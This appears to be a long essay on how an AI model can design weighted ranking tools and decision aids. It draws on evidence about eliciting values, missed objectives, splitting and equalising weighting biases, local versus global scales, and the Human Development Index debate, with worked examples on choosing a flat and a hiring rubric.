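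Now suppose the employer believes that people learn everything the job requires in three years. The scale should then stop at three years, which gives the first applicant 1 for experience and the second 0.67. With equal weights the totals are 0.80 and 0.78, and the second applicant scores higher if the test gets more than 53% of the weight. An assistant that asked only about weights would therefore miss the most useful question for this employer, which is "After how many years does more experience stop helping?"

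Adjustable weights were enough protection in the flat tool, but they protect job applicants less because applicants, like the landlord's prospective tenants, cannot change them. Mistakes are also hard to spot, since an employer never sees how a rejected applicant would have done the job. The assistant should therefore ask the employer what the job requires before writing the rubric, including whether any cut-off, such as a degree, is necessary.

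Gender, race and age need separate treatment. A gender column in the employer's spreadsheet does not settle whether the score should use it, and Sun and colleagues found that models often turned such columns into points without being asked. Many countries forbid employers to give points for gender or race, so the assistant should not offer a slider or ask a question that presents the choice as a matter of taste. It should leave the column out of the score and say so, since the employer supplied the information and may assume that the rubric uses it.

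### Evidence on asking people about their values

The best evidence on whether it helps to ask comes from medicine. Patient decision aids are leaflets, videos and interactive programs that describe the benefits and harms of the treatments for a condition and help patients work out what matters to them. Many include a values clarification method, an exercise such as rating how much one minds each side effect or weighing length of life against quality of life.

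In the Cochrane review *Decision aids for people facing health treatment or screening decisions*, Stacey and colleagues (2024) pooled 209 trials with 107,698 participants. Compared with usual care, decision aids raised patients' knowledge scores by about 12 points out of 100 and lowered scores for feeling unclear about their own values by about 8 points out of 100. In the 21 trials that measured whether choices were both well informed and in line with patients' values, patients with an aid were 1.75 times as likely to make such a choice. If 20 in 100 patients did so under usual care, about 35 would with an aid. The aids made no clear difference to regret.

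These trials tested whole packages, so they don't show how much of the effect came from asking about values and how much from explaining the treatments. *Clarifying Values* (Witteman and colleagues, 2021) came closer by reviewing 43 randomised trials of the exercises themselves and pooling results. The exercises reduced the share of people whose choice conflicted with their values by 4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 6). They also reduced decisional conflict, a measure of how uncertain and unsupported people feel about a decision, by 0.2 standard deviations.

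A reduction of 4 percentage points means that about 25 people would need to do the exercise for one of them to avoid a choice that conflicts with their values. Although this effect is small for a single user, it is worthwhile for an assistant with millions of users if the exercise is short. Exercises that used multi-criteria decision analysis were better than the others at matching choices to values, and they are also the closest in form to the flat tool.

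Researchers judge whether a choice fits someone's values by what that person reports about those values. People who have just written down their priorities may choose accordingly to be consistent, which may account for part of the 4 points. Medical choices are also more serious and less familiar than most requests to an assistant, and a clinician is usually there to explain the options, so someone comparing headphones has less to gain from writing down their priorities.

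In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts and colleagues (2025) tested a similar idea by having people make investment decisions with two AI assistants. One recommended what to do. The other, ExtendAI, waited for participants to write down their own reasoning and then built on it. ExtendAI fitted better into people's thinking and led to slightly better decisions. The recommending assistant took less mental effort to use and gave people more ideas that were new to them.

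The study was small and used one financial task, so the difference in outcomes is weak evidence, but the trade-off between the two assistants is more informative. An assistant that only asks for the user's criteria will miss any the user has not thought of, such as the length of the lease, while one that starts with a finished list may keep the user from raising their own. When building a decision aid, an assistant could ask what matters, then suggest two or three additions and let the user decide which to keep.

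### The case against asking first

The most common complaint is that questions tire people, and they do. A form with fifteen fields would drive most users to close the chat or click through at random, and random answers would be worse than sensible defaults. The medical trials give some idea of how much time a well-designed aid adds. Stacey and colleagues found that consultations lasted about 1.5 minutes longer when patients used the aid with the clinician, and no longer when they used it beforehand, though these figures leave out the time patients spent preparing. The four questions limit how many choices the assistant has to ask about, because they remove every choice that the request settled or that would not change the result, which leaves only one in the example of the three flats.

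Questions can also influence the user's answers. A user who reads "Is there a maximum commute?" may invent one, and a 30-minute maximum would remove flat C, which the same person might have preferred after seeing it. The open wording "anything that would rule a flat out" is safer than a list of boxes to fill, but its examples still draw attention to some limits over others. Asking first therefore doesn't make the assistant neutral, but it at least gives the user something visible to disagree with.

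Many people want a usable tool straight away, and would rather correct a draft than answer questions about something they cannot yet picture. The assistant can often deliver the flat table with equal weights and put the question about limits directly above it in the same reply. For long tasks, where waiting for an answer can waste hours, Anthropic similarly recommends that Claude look for ways to ask the question and keep working, or make its choices clear and reversible.

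Building first suits tools whose early results don't commit anyone to a decision, because people tend to stick with a first ranking, as they do with defaults. This matters little for three flats, which the user will visit before signing anything. But an employer with two hundred applications may start using a draft rubric within minutes and may send rejections before answering the question about experience.

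A deeper objection is that people may have no settled preference to ask about. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, reviewed evidence that people often form preferences as they answer, so the method of asking affects the answer. In the best-known experiments, people chose a bet with a likely small win over one with an unlikely large win, but set a higher price on the second when asked how much they would sell each bet for. Morton's remark that people are often unsure of their own objectives is consistent with this, as is Kim and colleagues' example of a traveller who asks for a rest stop only after seeing an exhausting plan.

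This objection is largely right about weights, so an assistant should not turn an early answer such as "commuting is very important" into a fixed 0.6. But the objection does not justify letting the assistant choose the weights, because its numbers are no closer to a preference that the user has yet to form. It is better to ask about concrete trade-offs after the user has seen the options, and to ask in more than one way.

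Suppose the user would pay at most 80 a month to save 15 minutes, which values a minute at about 5.3. When asked the reverse question, the same user would accept up to 20 extra minutes to save 150 a month, which values a minute at 7.5. The two rates conflict, and neither is the true one. But if an extra square metre is worth 3 a month to this person, flat C beats both A and B at either rate, so the assistant doesn't need to resolve the conflict. If the two rates produced different winners, the assistant should show both rankings and explain which trade-off made them differ.

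Limits can shift as well. Someone who names 1,000 as the most they can pay may reconsider on learning that 50 more would get them 25 extra square metres and a shorter commute. The tool can list the flats that a limit excluded and show how much each one missed it by, so that the user can revise the limit.

Finally, a user may want the assistant to decide. People often delegate judgments to accountants and travel agents, and insisting that users set their own weights would do little to respect their autonomy. OpenAI's rules leave room for this. Its guidance on human agency is a default, and Newsroom America describes users as directing the model's work within the boundaries that OpenAI and developers set.

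It can be hard to tell whether a user has delegated a choice or just not mentioned it. "Rank these flats" does not delegate the choice of weights, because the user may not know that there are any. "Pick sensible weights for a couple who both work from home" does, and it also suggests that commuting matters less to them. In terms of the test, that request settles who chooses. The assistant should then stop asking, choose the weights, and state its choice in a sentence so that the user can take the decision back.

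An employer can delegate in the same way, but only the employer's own part of the judgment. Writing "you decide what counts" saves the employer from setting weights, but it doesn't help the applicants, who never agreed to this. If the assistant doesn't know what the job involves, it should still ask before scoring anyone.

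## Choosing and grouping the criteria

A criterion missing from a ranking tool has a weight of zero, however much the user cares about it. Suppose flat C is a dark basement and the other two flats are bright. If the assistant adds light as a fourth criterion, scores A and B at 1 and C at 0, and keeps the weights equal, the totals become A 0.50, B 0.55 and C 0.50, so flat B now wins. Nothing in the table with three criteria showed the user that light was missing, and many users would not have thought of it themselves.

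### How many objectives people miss

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well people can list their objectives for a decision, which a scoring tool would turn into criteria. Participants first wrote down every objective that mattered to them. They then saw a master list of about 30, ticked the ones that mattered, and matched their own entries to the ticked ones. An objective counted as missed if the participant ticked it without having written it down.

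| Decision | People analysed | Objectives ticked | Listed unaided | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing an MBA course (already made) | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| The same, for executive MBA students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Choosing a summer internship (still open) | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The last three columns are averages per person. In all three studies, people missed slightly more than half of the objectives they later said were relevant, and the missed objectives were often important. In the first study, 71% of participants missed at least one of their top five, and 10% missed their most important one. They ranked the objectives straight after the matching, so some may have favoured their own entries. When the second group ranked theirs a week later, the figures were 79% and 35%.

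The internship students had a week to think, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still missed about as much as the others. They rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 on average on a scale from 1 to 9, and the ones they had listed at 7.4.

Keeney had found something similar at Seagate Software, which a disc-drive maker was assembling from about a dozen firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each and let them revise their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named 14. This is weaker evidence of forgetting because it compares one person with a whole management team. However, the executives did agree on the combined list when they saw it.

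Participants in the three studies may have ticked objectives they didn't care about, since ticking a box is easy. Bond and colleagues answer that participants were anonymous and were unlikely to give high ratings to objectives they had ticked for show. The internship students also gave a low rating, 2.9, to an irrelevant objective the researchers had added, but it appeared only at the rating stage, so it can't show how freely people ticked. The matching probably understated how many objectives students had missed, since some credited themselves with objectives they had barely hinted at. The studies did not test whether missing an objective led to worse decisions.

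### Suggestions that remind and suggestions that replace

An assistant can produce a master list in seconds, which makes it a good way to remind users of criteria they have forgotten. But a student who ticks "gives me pride from landing a prestigious internship" may be remembering an old wish or picking up a new one, and the studies don't show which. The first study also somewhat supports the earlier worry that a finished list may keep users from raising their own criteria. Participants had written down an average of 1.8 objectives that matched nothing on the master list, even though the researchers had consulted former students when compiling it. Someone who saw only the master list might never have mentioned those objectives.

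Lists written by AI models have had larger gaps. *ChatGPT vs. Experts*, by Simon and Siebert, tested whether models can write good sets of objectives for organisations and public policy. According to *Generative AI Can Brainstorm Objectives but Needs Human Expertise for Decision Quality*, a press release from its publisher, INFORMS, the paper compared the models' sets with those of professional analysts in six published studies. Most of the models' objectives were reasonable individually, but the sets were "highly flawed" because they left out important considerations, included inessential ones and repeated themselves. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, so current assistants may do better. Users can still miss such flaws if they only check whether each item is sensible.

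Prompts can help people think of more objectives without listing the objectives for them. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (2010), Bond, Carlson and Keeney asked students why they had missed so many of their own objectives when choosing a poster for their room. Of the 78 who gave usable answers, about half said they had thought too narrowly and about a third said they had not thought hard enough. In later experiments, two prompts helped people list more objectives with no loss of quality. One gave them the names of categories to think about, and the other challenged them to do better and warned that important objectives were missing. Other prompts, such as sample objectives, helped less.

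For the flats, an assistant could therefore write, "Most people leave out things that matter to them. Is there anything about the building, the street or the lease?" A user who answers "the street has to be quiet" has come up with that criterion without the assistant naming it. The categories still influence the answer, since they are unlikely to prompt anyone to mention the neighbours' politics, but the user has more freedom than with a finished list.

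### Proxies and double counting

Assistants tend to use the information at hand, which is often only a proxy, or indirect measure, for what the user cares about. A listing gives the address, so distance to the office is easy to calculate, while travel time requires a timetable. Suppose flat A is 10 km from the office but the trip takes two slow buses, flat B is 12 km away, and flat C is 20 km away on a fast train line. If the tool uses distance instead of travel time, the commute scores become 1 for A, 0.8 for B and 0 for C. Flat A then gets the highest overall score, 0.67, against 0.50 for C and 0.33 for B, although it has the longest commute.

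Labelling the column "distance" does not fully solve this, because the user then has to work out how many minutes a kilometre takes. Marttunen, Belton and Lienert (2018), in *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*, describe an earlier experiment on pollution control in which people gave too much weight to the level of emissions compared with the illness they caused. In a hiring rubric, a degree is a proxy for what someone can do, and an applicant who learned the same skills at work loses points because the proxy is convenient for the employer.

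A list of criteria counts one concern twice if it contains both a goal and a means to that goal. Living near a station is a means to a short commute, so a tool that scores both may count the commute twice. Whether the two criteria overlap depends on the user, so the assistant can't tell from the names of the criteria. Bond and colleagues point out that some people want knowledge only because it leads to a pay rise, while others value it for itself. Similarly, someone who takes the train to see their parents every weekend has a second reason to live near a station.

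Double counting is harder to see when the overlapping criteria have less similar names. A hiring rubric might list communication, confidence and presentation, all scored from one interview. A nervous applicant then loses points three times for the same nervousness. Voting quizzes have a similar problem when several statements measure the same attitude.

### One commute, three criteria

Splitting a criterion to add detail is a form of double counting. Suppose the assistant replaces the commute with three criteria: minutes each way, hours of travel a week, and how late the user can leave home in the morning. All three follow from the travel time, so A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 0.5 on each. The tool now has five criteria, and the assistant gives each a weight of one fifth.

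| Flat | Rent | Minutes each way | Hours a week | Leaving time | Area | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

Flat B now wins instead of C, though no fact about the flats has changed and the user has stated no new priority. The weights are still equal, but commuting now takes three fifths of the total instead of one third. A minute saved on the commute is now worth 30 a month instead of 10, while a square metre is still worth 12. Flat C is 150 cheaper than B and has 20 more square metres, worth 240, but its extra 15 minutes now count as a loss of 450.

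Splitting the commute into two criteria would not have been enough to change the winner, since C would still have led by 0.63 to 0.55. The user cannot tell how close the tool is to producing a different winner.

One way to fix this is to group the criteria. Giving the three commuting criteria a combined weight of one third restores the original totals. But the choice of groups also affects the result. Suppose the assistant goes back to three criteria and puts commuting and area under "quality of life" and rent under "cost". If each group gets half the weight, rent counts for 0.5 and the other two for 0.25 each. Flat C still wins with 0.63, but A rises to 0.50 and B falls to 0.30, so A moves ahead of B.

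### Whether users correct for splitting

Splitting the commute into three criteria has its full effect when users leave the weights equal. Users who set their own weights could cancel the effect by giving each commuting criterion a third of the weight they would have given the commute as a whole. If they don't, they show what decision analysts call splitting bias, where a concern gains weight because the list describes it in more detail.

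Hämäläinen and Alaja (2008), in *The threat of weighting biases in environmental decision analysis*, looked for this bias in a real dispute over regulating a lake and river system. They had local residents and university students weight the same concerns under different groupings, and tested whether instruction and training helped. Most students avoided the bias, but nearly all the residents showed it, and the total weight they gave a concern grew in proportion to the number of items under it. Marttunen and colleagues add that some of the students had treated the task as an arithmetic problem with a correct answer. People who use a tool from a chat assistant are probably more like the residents, and they get no training.

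*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* (Jacobi and Hobbs, 2007) proposes that these biases arise because people start with equal weights within each group of criteria, then adjust towards their real priorities but stop too soon. To test this, the researchers asked employees of an electricity company to weight economic and environmental criteria twice, once in groups and once in a single list. The differences between the two sets of weights fitted this explanation.

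In the flat tool, a user who cares equally about rent, commuting and area would start from five equal weights, which put 0.60 on commuting instead of the 0.33 they should have. If they corrected this only halfway, they would stop at 0.47. Flat C would then beat B by 0.63 to 0.52, so half the correction is enough to put these two flats in the right order for this user, though it might not be for a closer pair.

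Pöyhönen, Vrolijk and Hämäläinen (2001), in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, found that splitting a criterion could lower its total weight as well as raise it. They suggested that people's numbers mostly reflect the order of the criteria rather than how much each matters. Suppose a user ranks commuting first of three criteria and gives them 3, 2 and 1 points. Commuting gets 3 of the 6 points, a weight of 0.5. The assistant then splits commuting into travel time and crowding, and the user gives the four criteria 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The combined weight of the two parts rises to 0.7 if they rank first and second, but falls to 0.3 if they rank last because neither seems important by itself.

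### Group averages and real decisions

Some of the early evidence for splitting bias is flawed because it relies on averages over large groups. *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees* (Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen, 1998) warns that such averages do not describe individuals and drift towards even weights. If three people each put 0.8 on a different criterion and 0.1 on the other two, the average for every criterion is 0.33, though none of them is close to indifferent. If averages drift towards equal shares for every item on a list, a concern split into three items will gain weight on average, even if few individuals give it more weight when it is split.

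In an experiment described in Pöyhönen's *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees* (1998), people weighted two groups of criteria as wholes and gave the larger group 0.53 on average. When they weighted the criteria separately, the four in that group added up to 0.64. One participant was almost perfectly consistent, giving the group 0.77 and 0.79. Pöyhönen still concluded that individuals show the biases too, though less uniformly than the averages had suggested. The lake study supports this conclusion because it describes nearly all the residents, not just their mean.

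Researchers have also reported an equalising bias, a tendency to give criteria weights that are too similar. Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan (2021), in *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making*, had 146 students weight criteria for choosing a means of transport, using five methods. Grouping the criteria reduced the bias in all five. However, similar weights in such studies may reflect what people actually value. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe earlier work that avoids this problem by using tasks with known correct weights. In that work, people using swing weighting and another common method gave the minor criteria too much weight and the major ones too little.

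Most of these experiments used students, who had little at stake. Marttunen and colleagues therefore collected 61 real applications of multi-criteria decision analysis to environmental and energy problems, with 230 sets of weights. In most of these applications, people had weighted whole groups of criteria as well as the criteria inside each group. In 71% of the 103 sets that allowed the comparison, criteria in the smallest group had a higher average weight than those in the largest. In about a third of the sets, the two groups had roughly equal total weights, so each criterion in the larger group got correspondingly less. Jacobi and Hobbs's mechanism would produce that pattern if people start from equal weights for the groups and adjust them only slightly.

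The researchers call this the asymmetry bias, and it limits what grouping can fix. Three versions of one commute belong in one group because they are one concern. But if one group holds five separate concerns and another holds two, all equally important, the first should get 2.5 times the weight of the second, and people seldom make that adjustment.

Marttunen and colleagues found no equalising bias. The lowest weight on a main criterion averaged 0.15 and the highest 0.43, and only 5% of the sets of weights were close to equal. This is good evidence that people who care about a decision do not simply give every criterion the same weight, but weaker evidence that they are not pulled towards equal weights. Nobody knows the true weights in these cases, and someone whose true weights were 0.05 and 0.60 could also end up at 0.15 and 0.43. The applications also differ from a chat because an analyst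 often worked with the participants, many of whom represented organisations with a strong interest in the outcome.

### Building the list with the user

As the previous section suggested, an assistant can ask users what matters to them before offering additions. It can ask about limits in the same message: "What matters to you in a flat, and would anything rule one out?" A follow-up with category names and a warning that people usually forget something takes one more line. *Where AI Ends, Human Expertise Begins*, an article from Siebert's university, MCI, describes a procedure by Simon and Siebert with a similar start. The decision-makers write a list on their own, the AI then writes another, and they merge the two.

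The assistant should mark any criteria it adds as suggestions and leave them out of the score until the user accepts them. A user can easily say no to "You didn't mention light or noise. Should either count?" If the assistant instead mixes its additions in with the user's criteria and gives them weight, the user has to notice them before refusing them.

The third step is to test for overlap. For each pair of criteria that might measure the same thing, the assistant can ask the user a question such as "If all three flats had the same commute, would you still care about being near a station?" If the user says no, the assistant should remove one of the two criteria.

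The assistant can also compare the columns of scores. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues use correlations between criteria in this way in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies*. Two criteria that rank the options alike may overlap, one may be a means to the other, or they may share a cause, so a high correlation is a reason to ask about the criteria before deleting either. When two criteria rank the options in opposite orders, there is a trade-off between them, and this is where the weights matter most. Coincidences are common with only three flats, so the exact opposition between the rent and commute scores is little evidence about housing in general.

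Another check is to ask whether the best option could change if a criterion were missing. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues take this check from an older textbook. People find it hard to do in their heads, but an assistant can recalculate the result. Dropping rent or commuting leaves flat C first, but dropping area produces the three-way tie described earlier, so area deserves the most care. A criterion that makes no difference can stay if the user wants to see it.

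Long lists also need pruning because most of their criteria carry little weight. In the real applications with more than 15 criteria, 71% of the weights were 0.05 or lower, and in three cases the five to eight least important criteria together counted as much as the most important one. Marttunen and colleagues suggest looking for ways to simplify once a list passes 15 criteria.

The last step is to try the list on concrete options, because people often discover what they want by reacting to examples. *Supporting AI-Augmented Meta-Decision Making with InDecision* (Castañeda, Stec and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this. The user describes a decision and what they are looking for. A language model then generates eight options, some meant to challenge the stated criteria, and the user picks three. The model infers up to six criteria that might explain those picks. The user ranks, removes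 or adds criteria, and chooses between possible meanings of each. "Research acumen", for example, could mean published work, communication or experimental design. The cycle repeats with eight new options until the user is satisfied.

Choosing between meanings exposes vague criteria, but it can also encourage users to split one criterion into several. A user who kept all three meanings of research acumen as separate criteria, with equal weights, would triple the influence of research acumen relative to each of the other criteria.

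Eleven people piloted InDecision on their own real decisions. They kept thinking of new criteria while looking at the options, but had forgotten most of them by the time they had to enter them, so the designers now favour showing options and criteria side by side. Some participants also found a ranked list too simple, because how much they cared about one criterion depended on another. The pilot had no comparison group and did not measure whether the final criteria were better, so it supports testing criteria against options only as a promising design.

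An assistant can do a small version of this in the chat. It might invent a flat D that costs 950, is 25 minutes away, has 68 square metres and sits above a bar that closes at 3 a.m. On the original three criteria, D scores 0.86, well ahead of C. If the user says they would never live there, the list needs a criterion for noise or a rule that excludes such flats.

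## Setting scales, cut-offs and the rule that combines scores

Once the user has agreed to the criteria, the tool has to turn 900 a month and 50 minutes into numbers it can combine. Most tools use one formula:

score = (value − worst) / (best − worst)

A local scale takes "worst" and "best" from the options being compared, while a global scale uses end points that somebody fixed in advance. Flat A's rent of 900 is the lowest of the options, so it scores 1 on the local scale. On a global scale from 1,500 (worst) to 600 (best), it scores (900 − 1,500) / (600 − 1,500) = 0.67.

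### An added flat that changes the winner

Suppose a user on a tight budget sets the weights at 0.6 for rent, 0.3 for commuting and 0.1 for area. On local scales, flat A scores highest. The user then pastes in a fourth listing, flat D, which costs 2,000 a month, has 50 square metres and is 35 minutes from work.

| Flat | Rent score before | Rent score after | Total before | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
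| A | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| D | – | 0 | – | 0.17 |

Flat D comes last by a wide margin, but adding it moves A from first to third. D widens the rent range from 300 to 1,100, so the 300-a-month difference between A and B now changes the rent score by only 0.27. The weights and the user's preferences are the same, but a minute saved on the commute is now worth about 18 a month instead of 5.

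This can happen whenever someone adds to a list, as people do when they look for flats over several weeks. It also gives a letting agent who wants to fill flat C a reason to send the user one very expensive listing. Morton describes a related reversal in choosing which projects to fund, where analysts give the worst project a value of zero. In doing so, they also make an assumption about the value of not doing a project at all.

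### The case for fixed end points

On a global scale, flat D cannot affect the other three. Monat argues for global scales mainly because local ones magnify small differences. In one of his examples, a buyer gives price a weight of 0.7 and compares three cars costing $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. On a local scale, those prices score 10, 5 and 0, and the cheapest car wins even though the most expensive is better in every other respect. If the buyer instead sets the ends of the scale at $12,000 and $20,000, the prices score 5.1, 5.0 and 4.9, and the most expensive car wins.

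Monat also tested global scales on 42 students and staff at an American university, using three similar cars. The best car ranked first for 100% of participants with global scales and 98% with local ones. The methods differed more on the other two cars. One matched or beat the other on everything except price, where it cost 100 dollars more. It ranked higher for all participants with global scales but for only 86% with local ones. In a similar test with televisions, the figures were 100% and 77%. Monat designed these tests to expose the weakness of local scales. He also changed how he asked for weights when he changed the scale, so the results don't show how much of the gap came from the scale.

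A drawback of global scales is that somebody has to choose the end points. Monat's participants named anything from $22,000 to $60,000 as a very poor price for a family car. For anyone who said $22,000, all three cars on offer scored below zero. End points also go out of date. One of Monat's colleagues thought a terrible price for a gallon of petrol was 40 cents in 1973 and $4 when Monat was writing.

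Two pairs of end points that both sound reasonable can produce different winners. In the earlier example of the budget-conscious user, let the commuting scale run from 60 minutes to 10 and the area scale from 30 square metres to 80. If the rent scale runs from 1,500 to 600, flat C wins with 0.53, against 0.49 for A and 0.48 for B. If it runs from 1,300 to 800, A wins with 0.57, against 0.53 for C and 0.40 for B.

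Global scales are still better for a list that may grow, because the user can see the end points and dispute them, whereas nobody chose the effect of flat D. The assistant can ask, "What monthly rent would you call excellent for this area, and what would be hopeless?" For people new to the city, it could suggest figures from local listings, since people in Monat's tests who didn't know a product mostly imagined their end points. For a short list that won't change, a local scale is acceptable if the user sets the weights while looking at its exact ranges.

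The tool also needs a rule for values outside the scale's range. If the lowest possible score is 0, a flat at 2,000 gets the same rent score as one at 1,500. Allowing negative scores preserves the difference, but one bad value can then outweigh all the other scores.

### Straight and curved scales

On a linear scale, every minute cut from a commute adds the same number of points, but many people don't value every minute equally. A parent might be able to take a child to school before a 45-minute commute but not before a 50-minute one. To this parent, getting from 50 minutes to 45 could matter as much as getting from 45 to 20.

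The assistant can build a curve from that one answer by giving 45 minutes a score of 0.5 and drawing a straight line from that point to each end of the scale. Each of the first five minutes saved then adds 0.1, and each later minute adds 0.02, so the tenth minute is worth a fifth as much as the first. Flat C's commute score rises from 0.5 to 0.7. With the budget weights and the original three flats on local scales, its total rises to 0.61, narrowly beating A.

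To check whether a straight-line scale fits without mentioning curves, the assistant can ask, "Which would help you more, cutting a 50-minute commute to 35 minutes or cutting a 35-minute one to 20?" If the user has no preference, a straight line will do. Otherwise, the assistant can ask which commute feels halfway between the two ends of the scale. Monat suggests fixing several such points, but one is usually enough for comparing three flats.

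### Limits on what a strength can make up for

When the tool adds the scores, on the rent scale from 1,300 to 800, flat A's low rent makes up for its 50-minute commute. Multiplying the scores makes this harder:

total = rent score^0.6 × commute score^0.3 × area score^0.1

Flat A's commute score of 0.2 now multiplies its total by 0.62, while Flat C's score of 0.5 multiplies its total by 0.81. Flat C wins by 0.52 to 0.48, although the facts, weights and end points are the same as when the tool added the scores and A won.

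Multiplying scores works badly with local scales, because the worst option on each criterion scores zero, and a single zero makes the product zero. Among the original three flats, A has the longest commute and B the highest rent, so both would get a total of 0. That would be fair to A if a 50-minute commute were unbearable, but on a local scale the zero only means that the other two commutes are shorter.

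A cut-off is stricter still, because no amount of space or saved time can make up for exceeding it. The rent cap of 1,000 rules out flat C for an extra 50 and leaves only flat A, which came last under equal weights. The cap is right if the user can't afford more, but not if they just picked a round number. The assistant can find out by asking, "Would you turn down a flat at 1,050 whatever else it offered?"

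If the tool uses local scales, it should apply the cut-off before scoring, because the order can change which option comes top. With the budget weights and a rent cap of 1,500, a tool that removes D and then scores the other three flats puts A on top. If it scores all four and then hides D, it puts C on top, even though the user sees the same three flats.

### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) scores countries on life expectancy, schooling and income in its Human Development Index. Until 2010, it combined the three scores using the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average. It now uses the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together. The geometric mean falls further below the arithmetic mean as the scores become more uneven. In a worked example from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025), Benin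 scores 0.628 for health, 0.396 for education and 0.550 for income. The geometric mean is 0.515, while the arithmetic mean would be 0.525.

The argument for the change was that a gain should count for more where a country is doing badly. Rodríguez (2010), then head of research at the office that produces the index, defended it in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*. He gave the example of a country that has just been through an HIV epidemic, which he argued should care more about improving health than it did before. In the additive formula, a year of life expectancy adds the same amount before and after the epidemic.

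Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, worked out what the new formula implies about trade-offs. If life expectancy falls by one year, how much must income per person rise to keep the index the same? For small changes, the formula gives:

income equal to one year of life = income × ln(income / minimum income) / (life expectancy − 20)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which UNDP uses for income so that each extra dollar counts for less in a richer country. The life expectancy scale starts at 20 years. Zimbabwe's income was 176 dollars per person and the minimum on the scale was 163, so the top line of the formula comes to about 13.5. Zimbabwe's life expectancy was about 27 years above the minimum, which makes a year of life worth about 50 cents of annual income. Ravallion's exact figure is 51 cents, compared with about 9,000 dollars in the richest countries.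 A policy that shortened Zimbabweans' lives by a year and raised their incomes by 52 cents a year would have raised the country's score.

This gap came from both taking the logarithm of income and multiplying the scores instead of adding them. With the logarithm, adding already made the value of a year of life proportional to income, and the richest country's income was 460 times the poorest's. Multiplying widened the gap to more than 17,000 times. With the 2010 end points, adding the scores would have valued a year of life in Zimbabwe at about 18 dollars. In a later paper, *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, Ravallion (2012) remarks that most users won't realise how much less longevity now counts in poor countries.

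Rodríguez replied that these figures are not values of life. He said the index measures capabilities, or what people are able to do with their lives, and an extra dollar adds almost nothing to those in a rich country. He also said the new formula had little effect on the overall picture, putting sub-Saharan Africa at 62.3% of the world average, compared with 64.1% under the old one. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, agreed that the old formula let high scores on one component make up too much for low scores on another, but asked why anyone would change a formula to alter trade-offs they think are irrelevant.

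Ravallion has the stronger argument, since how far one score can make up for another is itself a trade-off. Rodríguez's argument explains why income should matter a great deal to people close to subsistence, but it doesn't justify a figure as low as 51 cents, which depends heavily on where the income scale starts. According to Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, the minimum of 163 dollars was Zimbabwe's income in 2008. So UNDP had set zero at the lowest income in its data, as a local scale does, and then multiplied the scores. With a minimum of 100 dollars, the same calculation gives about 3.70 dollars instead of 51 cents.

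Anand also points out that if a country scores 0.5, 0.4 and 0, raising the first score to 0.8 leaves the geometric mean at zero but raises the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4. He quotes Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country. Anand wants UNDP to go back to the arithmetic mean, partly because he thinks an extra year of life should count the same in every country. UNDP still used the geometric mean in 2025, but it takes the arithmetic mean of the two schooling measures, so a high score on one can fully make up for a low score on the other.

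Ravallion prefers a third method, which curves each scale so that gains count for less at higher levels and then adds the scores. This limits how far a high score on one scale can make up for a low score on another, without making the value of a year of life depend on a country's schooling. *The 'Troubling Tradeoffs' Paradox and a Resolution* concludes that indices of this kind have more sensible trade-offs than the Human Development Index but produce less sensible rankings.

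An assistant that multiplies scores can do Ravallion's calculation for the user. On the rent scale from 1,300 to 800, a minute saved is worth 5 a month in every flat if the scores are added. If they are multiplied, it is worth 20 in flat A, 5 in C and 1.25 in B. The assistant can then ask, "Would you pay 20 a month to take a minute off a 50-minute commute, but only about 1 to take a minute off a 20-minute one?" Many people would agree with the general pattern, though perhaps not with those amounts.

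### Missing data, ties, rounding and pass marks

Every tool also needs smaller rules, which an assistant can easily write into the code without mentioning. With equal weights and the rent scale from 1,500 to 600, flat B scores 0.51 and flat A scores 0.39. If the listing for flat C doesn't give its floor area, C's total depends on how the tool fills in the missing value.

| Rule for the missing area | C's total | C's place |
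|---|---|---|
| Count it as zero | 0.33 | Third |
| Use the average score of the other two flats | 0.45 | Second |
| Leave area out for C and average the rest | 0.50 | Second |
| Find out that it is 70 m² | 0.60 | First |

Counting a blank as zero is the harshest of these rules, and it is easy to do by accident because many programs treat an empty cell as 0. The assistant can instead work out when the missing value would change the ranking and say, "Flat C comes first if it has more than about 57 square metres. Can you ask the landlord?" For a hiring rubric, it should ask why the data are missing: "Did these applicants refuse the test, or did nobody invite them to take it?"

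UNDP documents how it fills in missing income figures. For countries with no figure for 2023, it takes the latest one and applies growth rates from other sources. Anand criticises a less defensible rule in another UNDP index that also multiplies scores together. In 2010, UNDP entered 0.1% for countries with no women in parliament, to avoid multiplying by zero. Anand asks why it did not enter 0.01%, which would have given those countries a noticeably different result.

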